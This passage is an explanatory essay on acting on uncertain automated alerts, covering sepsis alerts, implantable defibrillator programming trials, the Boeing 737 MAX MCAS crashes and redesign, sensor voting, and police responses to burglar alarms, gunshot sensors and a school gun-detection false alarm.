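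The 4% figure is an average from observational studies, and delay probably raises the risk of death more in shock and less in mild cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support* describes a randomized study of 598 emergency patients in which an alert to clinicians and pharmacists cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a Thai trial, the median fell from 50 minutes to 46. At 4% an hour, even the larger time saving would reduce deaths by only about 3%, far less than the 15% in SCREEN. If both estimates are right, most of the benefit must come from something else, such as closer observation, fluids or an earlier move to intensive care. Staff can take most of these steps on weak evidence, because they do little harm to a patient who turns out not to have sepsis.

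Doctors can make early antibiotics partly reversible as well. They take blood for culture before the first dose, so that the drug doesn't affect the result, and review the prescription a day or two later when the results are back. If the tests and the patient's progress point to another cause, they stop the drug. This limits the harm of a false alarm to a few doses, but only if someone does the review, and by then the alert that started the treatment may no longer be on the screen.

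## Implanted defibrillators that wait before giving a shock

In a hospital, a nurse or doctor reviews an alert before treatment, but an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) has to act without one. Doctors place this small battery-powered device in the chest of people at risk of sudden cardiac death, usually with a wire leading into the heart. When it detects a lethal rhythm, it can give an electric shock within seconds, wherever the patient is. A doctor programs in advance what will trigger the shock. Because those settings are numbers, researchers can assign them to patients at random and count the outcomes.

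### From heartbeat to shock

The device detects two dangerous heart rhythms. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver and stop pumping blood, which kills within minutes unless a shock restores the rhythm. In ventricular tachycardia, the lower chambers beat too fast, which may end by itself after a few seconds or turn into fibrillation. The device also has to ignore a fast pulse with a harmless cause, such as exercise, and rapid rhythms that start in the upper chambers, which rarely need a shock.

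The defibrillator assesses a heart rhythm by its rate, its duration and the shape of its electrical signal. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, the heart must first exceed a programmed rate for a programmed time. A typical older setting required 18 of the last 24 beats to be fast. At moderately fast rates, many devices then compare the signal's shape with a stored sample of the patient's normal heartbeat. Beats that start in the upper chambers usually match the sample because they spread along the normal path, unlike beats that start in the lower chambers. Some devices also check whether the rhythm began suddenly and whether it is regular.

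The device's responses increase in severity. For the slower rhythms, it may only keep a record. For faster ones, it can try pacing, a burst of small electrical pulses slightly quicker than the tachycardia, which can break the circuit sustaining it. Most patients feel little or nothing during pacing. The last step is a shock, which is very painful for anyone still conscious. *Early is on time* lists tissue damage, problems with the wire and psychological effects among the risks of a shock.

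### Three settings in 1,500 patients

For years, doctors programmed ICDs to act fast, since a missed fibrillation is fatal. Moss and colleagues (2012), in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, tested this practice in the MADIT-RIT trial. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients with weak hearts but no history of a sustained dangerous rhythm to one of three settings, and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. In the table, treatment means pacing or a shock. Inappropriate treatment is a response to a false alarm, given when the patient had neither ventricular tachycardia nor ventricular fibrillation.

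| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Response at 170–199 beats a minute | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Record only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| Response at 200–249 | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| Response at 250 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Patients with inappropriate treatment | 105 (20%) | 21 (4%) | 26 (5%) |
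| Patients with appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Deaths from any cause | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

Both stricter settings cut inappropriate treatment by more than three quarters, and fainting did not differ significantly between the groups. Most of the inappropriate treatments were pacing rather than shocks, so the trial is stronger evidence about inappropriate treatment in general than about inappropriate shocks.

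The death figures attracted more attention but are less certain. After adjustment for time, the risk of death was 55% lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one, with a plausible range of 15% to 76% lower. With the delayed setting it was 44% lower, but the range ran from 70% lower to 2% higher, so chance could explain the difference. The high-rate group had only five fewer deaths than the delayed group. Deaths were not the trial's main outcome, and the manufacturer Boston Scientific paid for the trial. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) called the results hypothesis-generating.

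The main change in the setting with the clearest fall in deaths was that it did not treat slower rhythms. Above 200 beats a minute, it waited only 1.5 seconds longer than the conventional setting. The trial therefore tested two ways of requiring more evidence, a more extreme signal and a longer-lasting one, and both avoided most of the false alarms.

### Why many rhythms needed no treatment

The stricter settings prevented some treatments that misread signals would have triggered. Rapid rhythms in the upper chambers often stay below 200 beats a minute, so a higher limit excludes many of them. Electrical noise from a damaged wire can also look like a very fast heartbeat, but it often comes in short bursts that end before a longer count is complete.

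Appropriate treatment fell from 22% of patients to 9% and 6% for a different reason. The devices had correctly identified ventricular tachycardia in these patients, but much of it would have stopped by itself. *State of the art of ICD programming* reports that in an earlier trial, among patients whose devices went straight to a shock, 34% of fast tachycardias ended during the roughly 3.3 seconds the device needed to charge. A correct alert can therefore still lead to an unnecessary shock, because the device detects only that the rhythm is present, not whether it will harm the patient if left alone. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* argues against counting every successful shock as a life saved for the same reason.

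The ADVANCE III trial isolated the effect of waiting. Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of long-detection interval vs standard-detection interval for implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, randomly assigned 1,902 patients to devices that required either 18 of 24 beats or 30 of 40 to be fast before giving treatment. At 200 beats a minute, the 12 extra beats take 3.6 seconds. Over about a year, the devices with the longer count delivered 346 treatments, compared with 557 for the others. First inappropriate shocks fell from 11.6 to 5.1 per 100 patient-years (100 patients followed for one year each). The American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) reports that hospital admissions also fell, from 51.7 to 42.1 per 100 patient-years.

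Deaths hardly differed, at 5.5 per 100 patient-years with the longer count and 6.3 with the standard one. This doesn't refute MADIT-RIT, because the extra delay was much shorter than in that trial's delayed group and the result is compatible with a modest benefit or harm. A 2024 review, *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, reports that analyses pooling the trials of longer detection found fewer deaths and no increase in fainting. It is well established that stricter settings prevent needless treatment. They probably also save some lives, but 55% likely overstates the reduction in deaths.

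Waiting also modestly improved precision. Arenal, Proclemer and colleagues (2016), in *Different impact of long-detection interval and anti-tachycardia pacing in reducing unnecessary shocks*, examined the ADVANCE III episodes that devices had treated with pacing. With the standard count, 208 of 284 episodes (73%) were truly ventricular, compared with 138 of 168 (82%) with the longer count. The extra beats showed whether the rhythm would last, but they came from the same sensor and so were not an independent check. No reasonable delay will exclude a misreading that lasts as long as a real threat, such as a rapid upper-chamber rhythm that continues for hours. To exclude it, the device needs the rate limit or the shape of the signal.

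### Pacing before the shock

Wathen, DeGroot and colleagues (2004), in *Prospective randomized multicenter trial of empirical antitachycardia pacing versus shocks*, tested whether pacing could replace the shock for fast tachycardias, which doctors had usually treated with shocks for safety. In their trial, PainFREE Rx II, they programmed the devices of 313 patients to pace first and those of 321 to shock first when the heart beat 188 to 250 times a minute. Pacing ended 229 of 284 episodes, or 81% (72% after adjustment for patients who had many episodes). Fainting, sudden death and the length of episodes were similar in the two groups, and quality of life improved more with pacing.

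Some of that success came from tachycardias that were about to stop without pacing. If 34% would have ended anyway, pacing ended only about 58% of the others. Later trials with longer detection times support this rough estimate, since more of the short episodes ended before pacing began. Arenal and colleagues found that pacing ended 63% of the tachycardias detected with the standard count but 52% of those detected with the longer one. Waiting might also have made the tachycardias harder to stop. But when pacing failed, the first shock worked at least as often after the longer count (91% against 78%, a difference that could be due to chance), so there is no sign that the delay made shocks less effective.

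Waiting and pacing worked well together. In ADVANCE III, devices with the standard count paced 208 real tachycardias, all of which would have led to shocks without pacing. The longer count reduced the number to 138, and pacing ended 72 of those, leaving 66. The devices paced while charging for a shock, so trying the milder action first did not delay the severe one.

*Assessment of Antitachycardia Pacing in Primary Prevention Patients* (Schuger, Joung and colleagues, 2024) reports the APPRAISE ATP trial, which tested whether pacing still adds much benefit when defibrillators already wait before treating. The trial randomly assigned 2,595 patients, all with modern detection settings, to one burst of pacing before any shock or to shocks alone. Over an average of 38 months, 129 patients in the pacing group and 178 in the shock-only group had at least one shock.

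The total number of shocks did not differ significantly, at 12.3 and 14.9 per 100 patient-years. The American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD–Systematic Evaluation of ATP* (2024) gives a possible reason. Pacing ended 54% of tachycardias but sped up 3.7%, and clusters of repeated arrhythmias were more than twice as common in the pacing group (5.3 against 2.3 per 100 patients). By five years, 15.1% of the pacing group and 13.5% of the shock-only group had died, a difference that chance could explain.

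Knops (2022), a trial comparing ordinary ICDs with a type that sits outside the heart and cannot pace to stop a tachycardia, had a similar result. The devices without pacing shocked 83 patients and the ordinary ones 57, but the total number of shocks was about the same, at 254 and 228. Pacing thus spares some patients their first shock without clearly reducing the total. Pacing is milder than a shock but can still do harm, so it needs its own evidence requirement.

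Manufacturers disagree about how strict that requirement should be. Some newer Biotronik devices can pace a fast, regular rhythm after 12 of 16 beats, before there is enough evidence for a shock. This is a graded response, but pacing this early will also treat more tachycardias that were about to stop on their own.

### When a few seconds are cheap

Waiting was safe in these trials partly because the extra delay was short compared with the time available. A person in fibrillation may faint within about 10 seconds, but lasting brain damage usually takes minutes. Waiting was also useful because each heartbeat, several times a second, provided new evidence about whether treatment was needed. If the tachycardia continued, the device could still try pacing before giving a shock.

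Expert advice now follows the trials. For patients who have never had a dangerous rhythm, a 2015 consensus statement by four heart-rhythm societies recommends that devices treat nothing slower than a limit set between 185 and 200 beats a minute, and wait 6 to 12 seconds or 30 beats before treating. Patients who have already had a dangerous rhythm need a limit below the rate of their own tachycardia. The statement also recommends checking for rhythms that start in the upper chambers, and trying pacing before a shock for most tachycardias. Bruce Wilkoff, its lead author, had argued for "waiting for certainty of detection" in an editorial on MADIT-RIT that Stuart quotes in *AHA*. He accepted that this would systematically miss some important arrhythmias. A precision of 82% falls short of certainty, but he was right that waiting involves this trade-off.

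### Patients whose devices did not act

Fainting is the most obvious risk of waiting. In ADVANCE III it occurred 3.1 times per 100 patient-years with the longer count and 1.9 times with the standard one. Chance could explain the difference, but the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to more than a threefold rise, so the trial did not show that waiting is harmless. If the increase is real, the longer count prevented about five first inappropriate shocks for each extra faint. Most patients would probably accept that trade-off, but someone who drives for a living might not.

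*Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes ten patients whose devices were working normally but did not treat fibrillation in time. Five died, four had a cardiac arrest and needed a shock from an external defibrillator, and a late shock from the implanted device rescued one.

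In nine of the ten, the rhythm never met the programmed conditions for treatment. Seven had rate limits that the consensus statement allowed but no published trial had tested in that manufacturer's devices.

One of these patients, a 62-year-old man, had a device that treated only rhythms above 200 beats a minute. Over 46 minutes it recorded a tachycardia that hovered around that limit and then turned into fibrillation, and he died without a shock. A limit of 182, which trials had tested in that maker's devices, would have caught the tachycardia. In another patient, the device detected fibrillation and began charging, but the electrical signals became too faint for it to count. Its last-second check, which is meant to prevent needless shocks, classified the rhythm as normal and canceled the shock, though the patient still needed it.

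A long count is safe only while the signal keeps arriving, and fibrillation can produce small, erratic signals that interrupt it. *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals* (Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues, 2024) describes one remedy, an Abbott algorithm that also reads a signal from more widely spaced electrodes, which may still show fibrillation when the usual signal fades. If the rate limit is high, the device may never treat a tachycardia that stays below it. The 2024 review mentions patients whose slow, untreated tachycardia led to heart or liver failure.

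Ten cases are too few to show how often such failures happen. Monkhouse, in *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, points out that doctors rarely read a device's memory after a patient dies. In one trial of 1,820 patients, researchers read the devices of 24 who had died suddenly and found an unsatisfactory response in six. Four had failed to give a needed shock, and the other two had set off the fatal rhythm by pacing. Monkhouse also cites evidence that American reports of untreated arrhythmias rose faster than the number of implants between 2019 and 2023, although greater awareness could have increased reporting.

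Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, acknowledge harm under the recommended settings and revise the advice for each manufacturer's devices. But they also see a bias in the other direction, because doctors record each failure in detail while patients never learn that a stricter setting spared them a needless shock. Both biases can operate at once. The randomized trials largely avoid them by counting every death, whatever its cause and whether or not anyone read the device's data, and they found no increase in deaths with stricter settings. This result supports the tested settings in the devices the trials used, but it is little evidence about untested combinations.

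Many doctors still program devices to act sooner. In *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, Saleh, Arnold and colleagues checked 1,815 European devices implanted between 2018 and 2022 and found that 69% did not meet the stricter standard. About a third allowed treatment at 180 beats a minute or less, a range in which MADIT-RIT had found much of the treatment unnecessary.

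## The Boeing 737 MAX and commands based on one sensor

An implanted defibrillator can reject a brief false signal by waiting for a few more heartbeats. Waiting would not have saved the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, because in each case a faulty sensor gave wrong readings for several minutes. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) acted on those readings and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Each aircraft had a second sensor that gave a different reading, but MCAS did not compare the two.

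### One reading, many commands

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. In very tight turns and close to a stall, when the wings lose lift, these engines make the control column feel lighter than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, allows. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. It tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and make the column heavier to pull. MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) notes that the aircraft does not normally fly in the conditions that call for MCAS.

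The trigger was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which rises as a stall approaches. A vane on each side of the fuselage measures it. The aircraft has two flight control computers, which alternate as the active one, and each used only the vane on its own side. When the reading passed a threshold, the active computer moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second. The largest command, 2.5 degrees, took just over nine seconds.

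Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But the NTSB, the American accident investigation board, explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that MCAS would give another command five seconds after the pilots released the switches if the reading was still high. If a pilot corrected slightly too little each time, the stabilizer would end up further nose-down after every cycle. Two uncorrected commands of 2.5 degrees were enough to move it to its physical limit of 4.2 degrees nose-down. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight controls engineer quoted in AVweb's *MCAS Certification Flawed*, called this "unlimited authority" because Boeing had limited the size of each command but not their total.

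MCAS also disabled an older safeguard. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts an automatic nose-down movement of the stabilizer. Boeing had to suspend this safeguard while MCAS was active, because pilots would be pulling back in the maneuvers MCAS was meant for. So their most natural reaction to a falling nose no longer stopped the stabilizer.

### Three flights with a faulty reading

The Lion Air aircraft flew twice with the same faulty vane. Mechanics installed it on October 28, 2018, and it read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the flight to Jakarta that evening. The stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, ran for about 96 minutes. MCAS activated 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the captain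 turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches. The crew then trimmed by hand and landed safely. The captain's reports did not mention the stick shaker or the switches.

The next morning, the crew of Lion Air 610 did not identify the problem. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept control with the trim switches, but then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the crew could no longer hold altitude. All 189 people on board died.

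On Ethiopian Airlines 302, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, 59 degrees above the right one. According to the NTSB, citing the preliminary Ethiopian report, the captain reversed only part of the first MCAS command. After the second, the crew cut off the electric trim with the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests someone had turned the system back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

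Boeing initially defended the design by saying that pilots could disable MCAS with the established procedure for a runaway stabilizer, FlightGlobal reports. The crew on the flight to Jakarta had done so. After the first crash, the FAA took that flight as a sign that an average crew could work out the problem, and ordered pilots to use the procedure while Boeing revised the software. This was weak evidence, because it came from a single crew that had needed 12 activations to find the answer. A runaway stabilizer usually moves continuously, whereas MCAS moved it in bursts and paused whenever the pilots trimmed. The Ethiopian crew used the switches but still lost control.

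### How Boeing could rely on one vane

Aircraft rules require failures with worse consequences to be rarer. A "major" failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one up to once in 10 million. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". European rules, quoted in the Boeing safety analysis that FAA (2022) released, also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe.

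Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would notice and correct it. That rating didn't require a second sensor or a fault tree, which is an analysis of how failures could combine to cause an accident. KNKT argues that more rigorous analysis could have exposed the dependence on one vane.

The original design allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, after flight tests showed that MCAS needed to move it further. Boeing kept the rating at major and did not update every safety document, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known of the change. KNKT concludes that the simulator tests of unwanted commands never covered the full 2.5 degrees, although its report records Boeing's statement that pilots had tried the largest low-speed command and rated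 its effect minor.

Neither version included the faulty reading. Boeing's tests moved the stabilizer directly, so the test pilots did not face the stick shaker or the false airspeed and altitude warnings that a bad vane also triggers. On the accident flight, the noise of the stick shaker may have hidden the sound of the spinning trim wheel, one of the cues Boeing expected pilots to notice. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated commands but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to fully undo each one.

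Boeing also assumed, following FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air captain pulled on the column in less than two seconds, but didn't use the trim switches until ten seconds into the first command and eight seconds into the second. Pilots were supposed to catch MCAS's errors but had never heard of the system. Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's agreement, partly because the company did not expect crews to encounter it in normal operation.

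The vanes were fairly reliable. Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations during or shortly after takeoff on 737s in 17 years, most of them due to faulty angle-of-attack readings. That is about one per 10 million flight hours, far better than the standard for a major failure and close to the standard for a hazardous failure. KNKT calculates a higher rate for the MAX, one vane failure per million hours of use, but bases it on a single failure. Even at the lower rate, half of all MCAS activations would be false if airline crews flew into a real high-angle situation only once in 10 million hours.

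### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX after the second crash and approved its return to service in November 2020 with new software. The table lists the main rules for MCAS.

| Rule | How it works | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare both vanes | The computer checks whether the two readings are within 5.5 degrees of each other | The differences were about 21 and 59 degrees, so both flights would have failed the check |
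| Switch off on disagreement | If the difference lasts for a set time, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight | MCAS would have given no nose-down commands |
| One activation per event | MCAS can act again only after the reading has fallen well below the threshold | A reading that stayed high would have caused one command, of 2.5 degrees at most |
| Limit the total | MCAS shuts down before the stabilizer moves so far that the column alone cannot control the aircraft | The commands could not have added up to a force the pilots couldn't hold |

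The first two rules together would probably have prevented both crashes. The crews would still have had the stick shaker and the false airspeed warnings, but the aircraft would have stayed where they trimmed it. The 5.5-degree margin is a compromise, since a smaller margin would switch MCAS off needlessly and a larger one would let more bad readings through. Boeing based it on the vanes' tolerances and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage.

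The other rules limit the damage if a bad reading gets past the comparison. Pilots can still pause MCAS with the trim switches, but when they let go, it can use only what remains of its original allowance. The limit on the total applies when a reading swings above and below the threshold, because each swing could otherwise count as a new event. Boeing says pilots can always override the maximum command with the control column.

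These limits matter because MCAS may still act on one vane. If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in a vane, it ignores that vane and MCAS continues using the other. A second fault on the same flight could then trigger a false command. The FAA considers this extremely improbable and notes that MCAS would issue only one command. That command could move the stabilizer only by an amount that the pilots can overcome.

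The FAA also required that safe flight after a stabilizer fault not depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure. When its review found an unlikely computer fault that did need a quick response, Boeing made each flight computer check the other's trim commands and block them if they were wrong for a total of one second. Boeing also made the vane-disagreement warning work on every MAX. It had previously worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

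### When switching off is dangerous

Switching MCAS off is safe because the aircraft can fly without it. The control column feels lighter than required during maneuvers that airliners rarely make, but the FAA's tests found acceptable stall behavior with and without the system. The same rule could cause an accident where inaction is dangerous. For example, a chemical plant that turned off its emergency cooling whenever two thermometers disagreed could explode because of one broken thermometer.

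The MAX's software update makes a similar distinction for the autopilot. In several modes, the autopilot now disconnects one second after the stick shaker starts. Boeing did not apply this rule when both autopilot channels are flying the last part of a landing, partly because pilots need the autopilot in poor visibility.

A computer with two sensors can detect that one is wrong but not which one. A third sensor can show which. On the flight to Jakarta, the captain compared the two pilots' displays with a standby instrument and concluded that the captain's display was faulty. In two-out-of-three voting, a computer makes this kind of comparison automatically and acts only when at least two of the three sensors indicate danger, so one broken sensor can't start or prevent the action by itself.

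Suppose that each sensor falsely indicates danger in 1% of harmless situations and misses 1% of real dangers, and that the sensors' errors are independent. If two sensors must agree before the system acts, it acts needlessly, called a false trip, only when both are wrong, which happens in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of harmless situations. But it misses a danger when either sensor does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. With two-out-of-three voting, a false trip requires at least two false signals, so its probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The probability of missing a danger is the same.

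| Signals needed to act | False trips per 10,000 harmless situations | Misses per 10,000 real dangers |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 100 | 100 |
| Two of two | 1 | 199 |
| Two of three | 3 | 3 |

Compared with using a single sensor, requiring two out of two sensors to agree nearly eliminates false trips but doubles the misses. Requiring two out of three reduces both by about 97%, but it needs a third sensor and produces slightly more false trips than two out of two, because any of three pairs could be wrong together.

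The better choice depends on how often the danger is present and how much harm each mistake does. If the danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 situations, two of two does less harm on average when a false trip is more than about a tenth as harmful as a miss. MCAS is well past that point because a miss makes the control column too light, while false commands brought down two aircraft. For the plant's emergency cooling, a false trip might stop production for a day and a miss might kill people, so two of three is better.

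The MAX still has only two vanes. When they roughly agree, its new software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous result. This smooths out a reading that swings back and forth, but the previous result is not new evidence, so it can't show which vane is wrong.

Voting also does little against a common-cause failure, in which one fault affects every sensor at once, as when ice forms on all the vanes. If such failures caused a tenth of each sensor's false signals, requiring two of three sensors to agree would produce about 12 false trips per 10,000 harmless situations instead of 3, and requiring two of two would produce 11 instead of 1. A similar fault could have occurred inside Lion Air's vane, which contained two separate devices for measuring its angle. Investigators found that one wrong switch setting on the repair shop's test equipment could have miscalibrated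 both.

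## Police response to burglar alarms, gunshot sensors and school cameras

A police dispatcher who receives an automated alert often has only one signal, from a building nobody can see into, whereas the redesigned flight computers on the 737 MAX can compare two sensors before acting. The dispatcher must decide whether to send officers, who may only drive past or may arrive with guns drawn. Police have the most experience with burglar alarms, which are nearly always false.

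### Burglar alarms and verified response

In *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for the US Department of Justice, Rana Sampson estimated that American police answered about 36 million alarm calls in 2002, at a cost of $1.8 billion. Between 94% and 98% were false, mostly because of owners' mistakes, faulty equipment or badly placed sensors. A visit typically took two officers about 20 minutes. If 3% of alarms are real, police spend about 22 officer-hours for each crime they find. Even when the alarm is real, the burglar has often left by the time they arrive.

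In these figures, an alarm counts as false when officers find no sign of a crime. Alarm companies object that a siren may frighten a burglar away before there is anything to find. That must happen sometimes, but people forgetting the code is a much more common cause of these alarms.

Under a policy called verified response, some cities send police to a burglar alarm only after a witness, a private guard, a camera or a microphone has confirmed signs of a break-in. Panic buttons are exempt because a person has to press them. Salt Lake City adopted the policy in December 2000, and dispatches to alarms fell by about 90%. The police department also reported quicker responses to other calls and no rise in burglary. The fall in dispatches follows almost automatically from the rule. The burglary figures are weaker evidence of the policy's effect, since burglary changes from year to year for many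 reasons and there is no comparison group for a single city.

Seattle followed in October 2024, when its police force was short of officers. The department had received about 13,000 burglar alarm calls in 2023, and fewer than 4% led to an arrest or a crime report. If each visit took two officers 20 minutes, answering them all would take about 8,700 officer-hours a year, the work of roughly four full-time officers. Saving that time makes a modest difference to a large city, but it matters more on a busy night when several alarms go off at once.

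Verified response also applies to real burglaries, and Seattle's figures imply as many as 500 of these a year. If no camera or witness confirms one, the police don't come. The alarm industry's main objection is that the policy moves the cost and danger of checking alarms from the police to owners and guards. A jeweler can pay for cameras and a guard more easily than a corner shop can. Dallas applied the policy to businesses in 2006 and abandoned it within about two years.

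The alarm industry prefers permits, fines for repeated false alarms, and a rule that the monitoring company must phone two numbers before calling the police. A second call catches many mistakes, because the person who set off the alarm is often still in the building or on the way back. But it doesn't help when a loose door triggers a sensor at night and nobody answers either phone. Owners are also fined only after the police have made the wasted trip.

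A 2023 standard from The Monitoring Association, a trade group, comes closer to a graded response. It sorts alarms into five levels, from 0, which needs no police, to 4, which indicates a likely threat to life. An alarm with no further information is a 1, and signs that an unknown person is inside raise it to a 2. Each police department can decide how quickly to respond to each level. A dispatcher can treat an alert from a lone motion sensor differently from camera footage of someone breaking a window, although both would once have been reported as "burglar alarm".

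British police also consider each system's record. Under National Police Chiefs' Council policy, they normally stop responding to an intruder alarm after three false calls in 12 months. They resume only after the owner fixes the problem and shows that the alarm is reliable. Newer systems also need confirmation before the first police visit, such as signals from two separate detectors. These detectors must cover different areas or work in different ways, so that a single spider or draft cannot easily trigger both.

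Police can be much more confident in an alert from a system that has given few false alarms. Suppose a shop has a 2% chance of a burglary each year and its alarm would detect one. If the alarm also gives three false alarms a year, an activation has about a 0.7% chance of being real. If it gives one false alarm every ten years, the chance is about 17%. The British rule therefore directs officers to more reliable alarms and gives owners a reason to maintain them. But a shop with a bad sensor also loses police protection from real burglaries, even though the installer may be at fault rather than the owner.

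### Gunshot sensors

Gunshot sensors are harder to evaluate than burglar alarms because gunfire on a street may leave nothing for officers to find, while at a building they can look for a broken lock. The best-known system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones on roofs and lampposts. Software locates a bang by comparing when it reaches each microphone, and classifies the sound. A reviewer at the company listens to the recording and, usually within a minute, either discards it or sends police an alert.

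In August 2021 Chicago's Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts that the company had confirmed as probable gunshots between January 2020 and May 2021, or about 97 a day. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Some alerts had no record of what officers found, and among the 41,830 with a recorded outcome, the share was 10.9%.

The company replied that its system was 97% accurate and that a lack of evidence doesn't mean there was no shot. Shooters leave, casings roll into drains, and officers may miss evidence in the dark, so the precision could be higher than 9.1%. However, the 97% figure depended on police telling the company about errors, and officers who find nothing usually have no reason to report one. The true precision is probably between the two numbers, but neither side's data is enough to estimate it.

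A common argument for the sensors, that most gunfire goes unreported, has a similar problem. The economists Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac estimated in 2016 that only about 12% of gunfire incidents led to an emergency call reporting shots. They counted incidents using ShotSpotter detections, so every firework misclassified as gunfire would make the public seem less likely to call.

Studies of outcomes avoid some of this dispute because researchers don't have to establish whether each bang was a gunshot. Eric Piza and colleagues found that police in Kansas City recovered more guns and shell casings in areas with sensors, but that shootings did not fall. Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares studied the gradual introduction of the sensors across Chicago's police districts. They found that dispatchers took about a minute longer to send officers to the most urgent emergency calls after the sensors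 arrived, and that officers reached the scene nearly two minutes later than before. The delays were larger when fewer officers were on duty. Sending a car to a weak alert can therefore delay urgent help elsewhere, which can be fatal, even though the dispatch looks harmless and reversible.

Chicago let its contract for gunshot sensors end in September 2024. New York kept its sensors despite a June 2024 audit in which the city's comptroller found that 8% to 20% of alerts in the sampled months were confirmed as shootings. A city has some reason to keep the sensors if it mainly wants evidence and faster help for victims, but much less if it expected them to reduce shootings.

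The alerts also shape what officers expect to find. In January 2024, Chicago officers answering a gunshot alert fired at an unarmed person who had been setting off fireworks, and missed. The Inspector General had earlier found that some officers cited the number of past alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there. If many of those alerts were false, they could make a neighborhood look more dangerous than it was and lead officers to stop people on unconfirmed evidence.

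### The alert at Kenwood High School

Unlike most burglar alarms, a camera alert includes an image that its recipients can examine. On October 20, 2025, three trained reviewers used such an image to identify a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and canceled the alert within two minutes, but armed police still came.

The district had introduced Omnilert in 2023. The software searches security camera footage for guns. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), when it finds a possible gun, it estimates the likelihood of a threat. If the estimate passes a threshold, Omnilert's staff review the image and can forward it to the district. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert. Only they are supposed to call the police, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Principals and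 other staff receive the alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

That evening, 16-year-old Taki Allen was holding a bag of Doritos while he waited with friends for a ride home from football practice. The table shows how the message passed from the software to the patrol officers. The times come from the district's account, and the number of recipients comes from a report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, as described by the news site The Banner.

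| Time | Who passed on what | What could have stopped the response |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7:04 p.m. | The software flagged a possible gun to Omnilert's reviewers | The reviewers could have discarded the image |
| 7:04 | Omnilert sent the alert to 15 people, 5 in the school system and 10 in the police | The district's safety staff had authority to cancel |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison reviewed the images and canceled the alert | They had done so, and safety staff did not call the police |
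| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school | The principal could have checked its status, and the officer could have asked the safety office |
| After 7:17 | The school's officer contacted the local precinct because it was after hours | The precinct could have checked with the police recipients of the alert |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Officers could still have watched and questioned the students before drawing guns |

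According to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026), the students' complaint alleges that six police cars had surrounded them by 7:21, two minutes before the district says the first officer arrived. Officers, many with guns drawn, forced the four teenagers to the ground, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer allegedly thanked them for not running, which "would have been a real problem". After finding no gun, officers allegedly complained about "stupid AI cameras".

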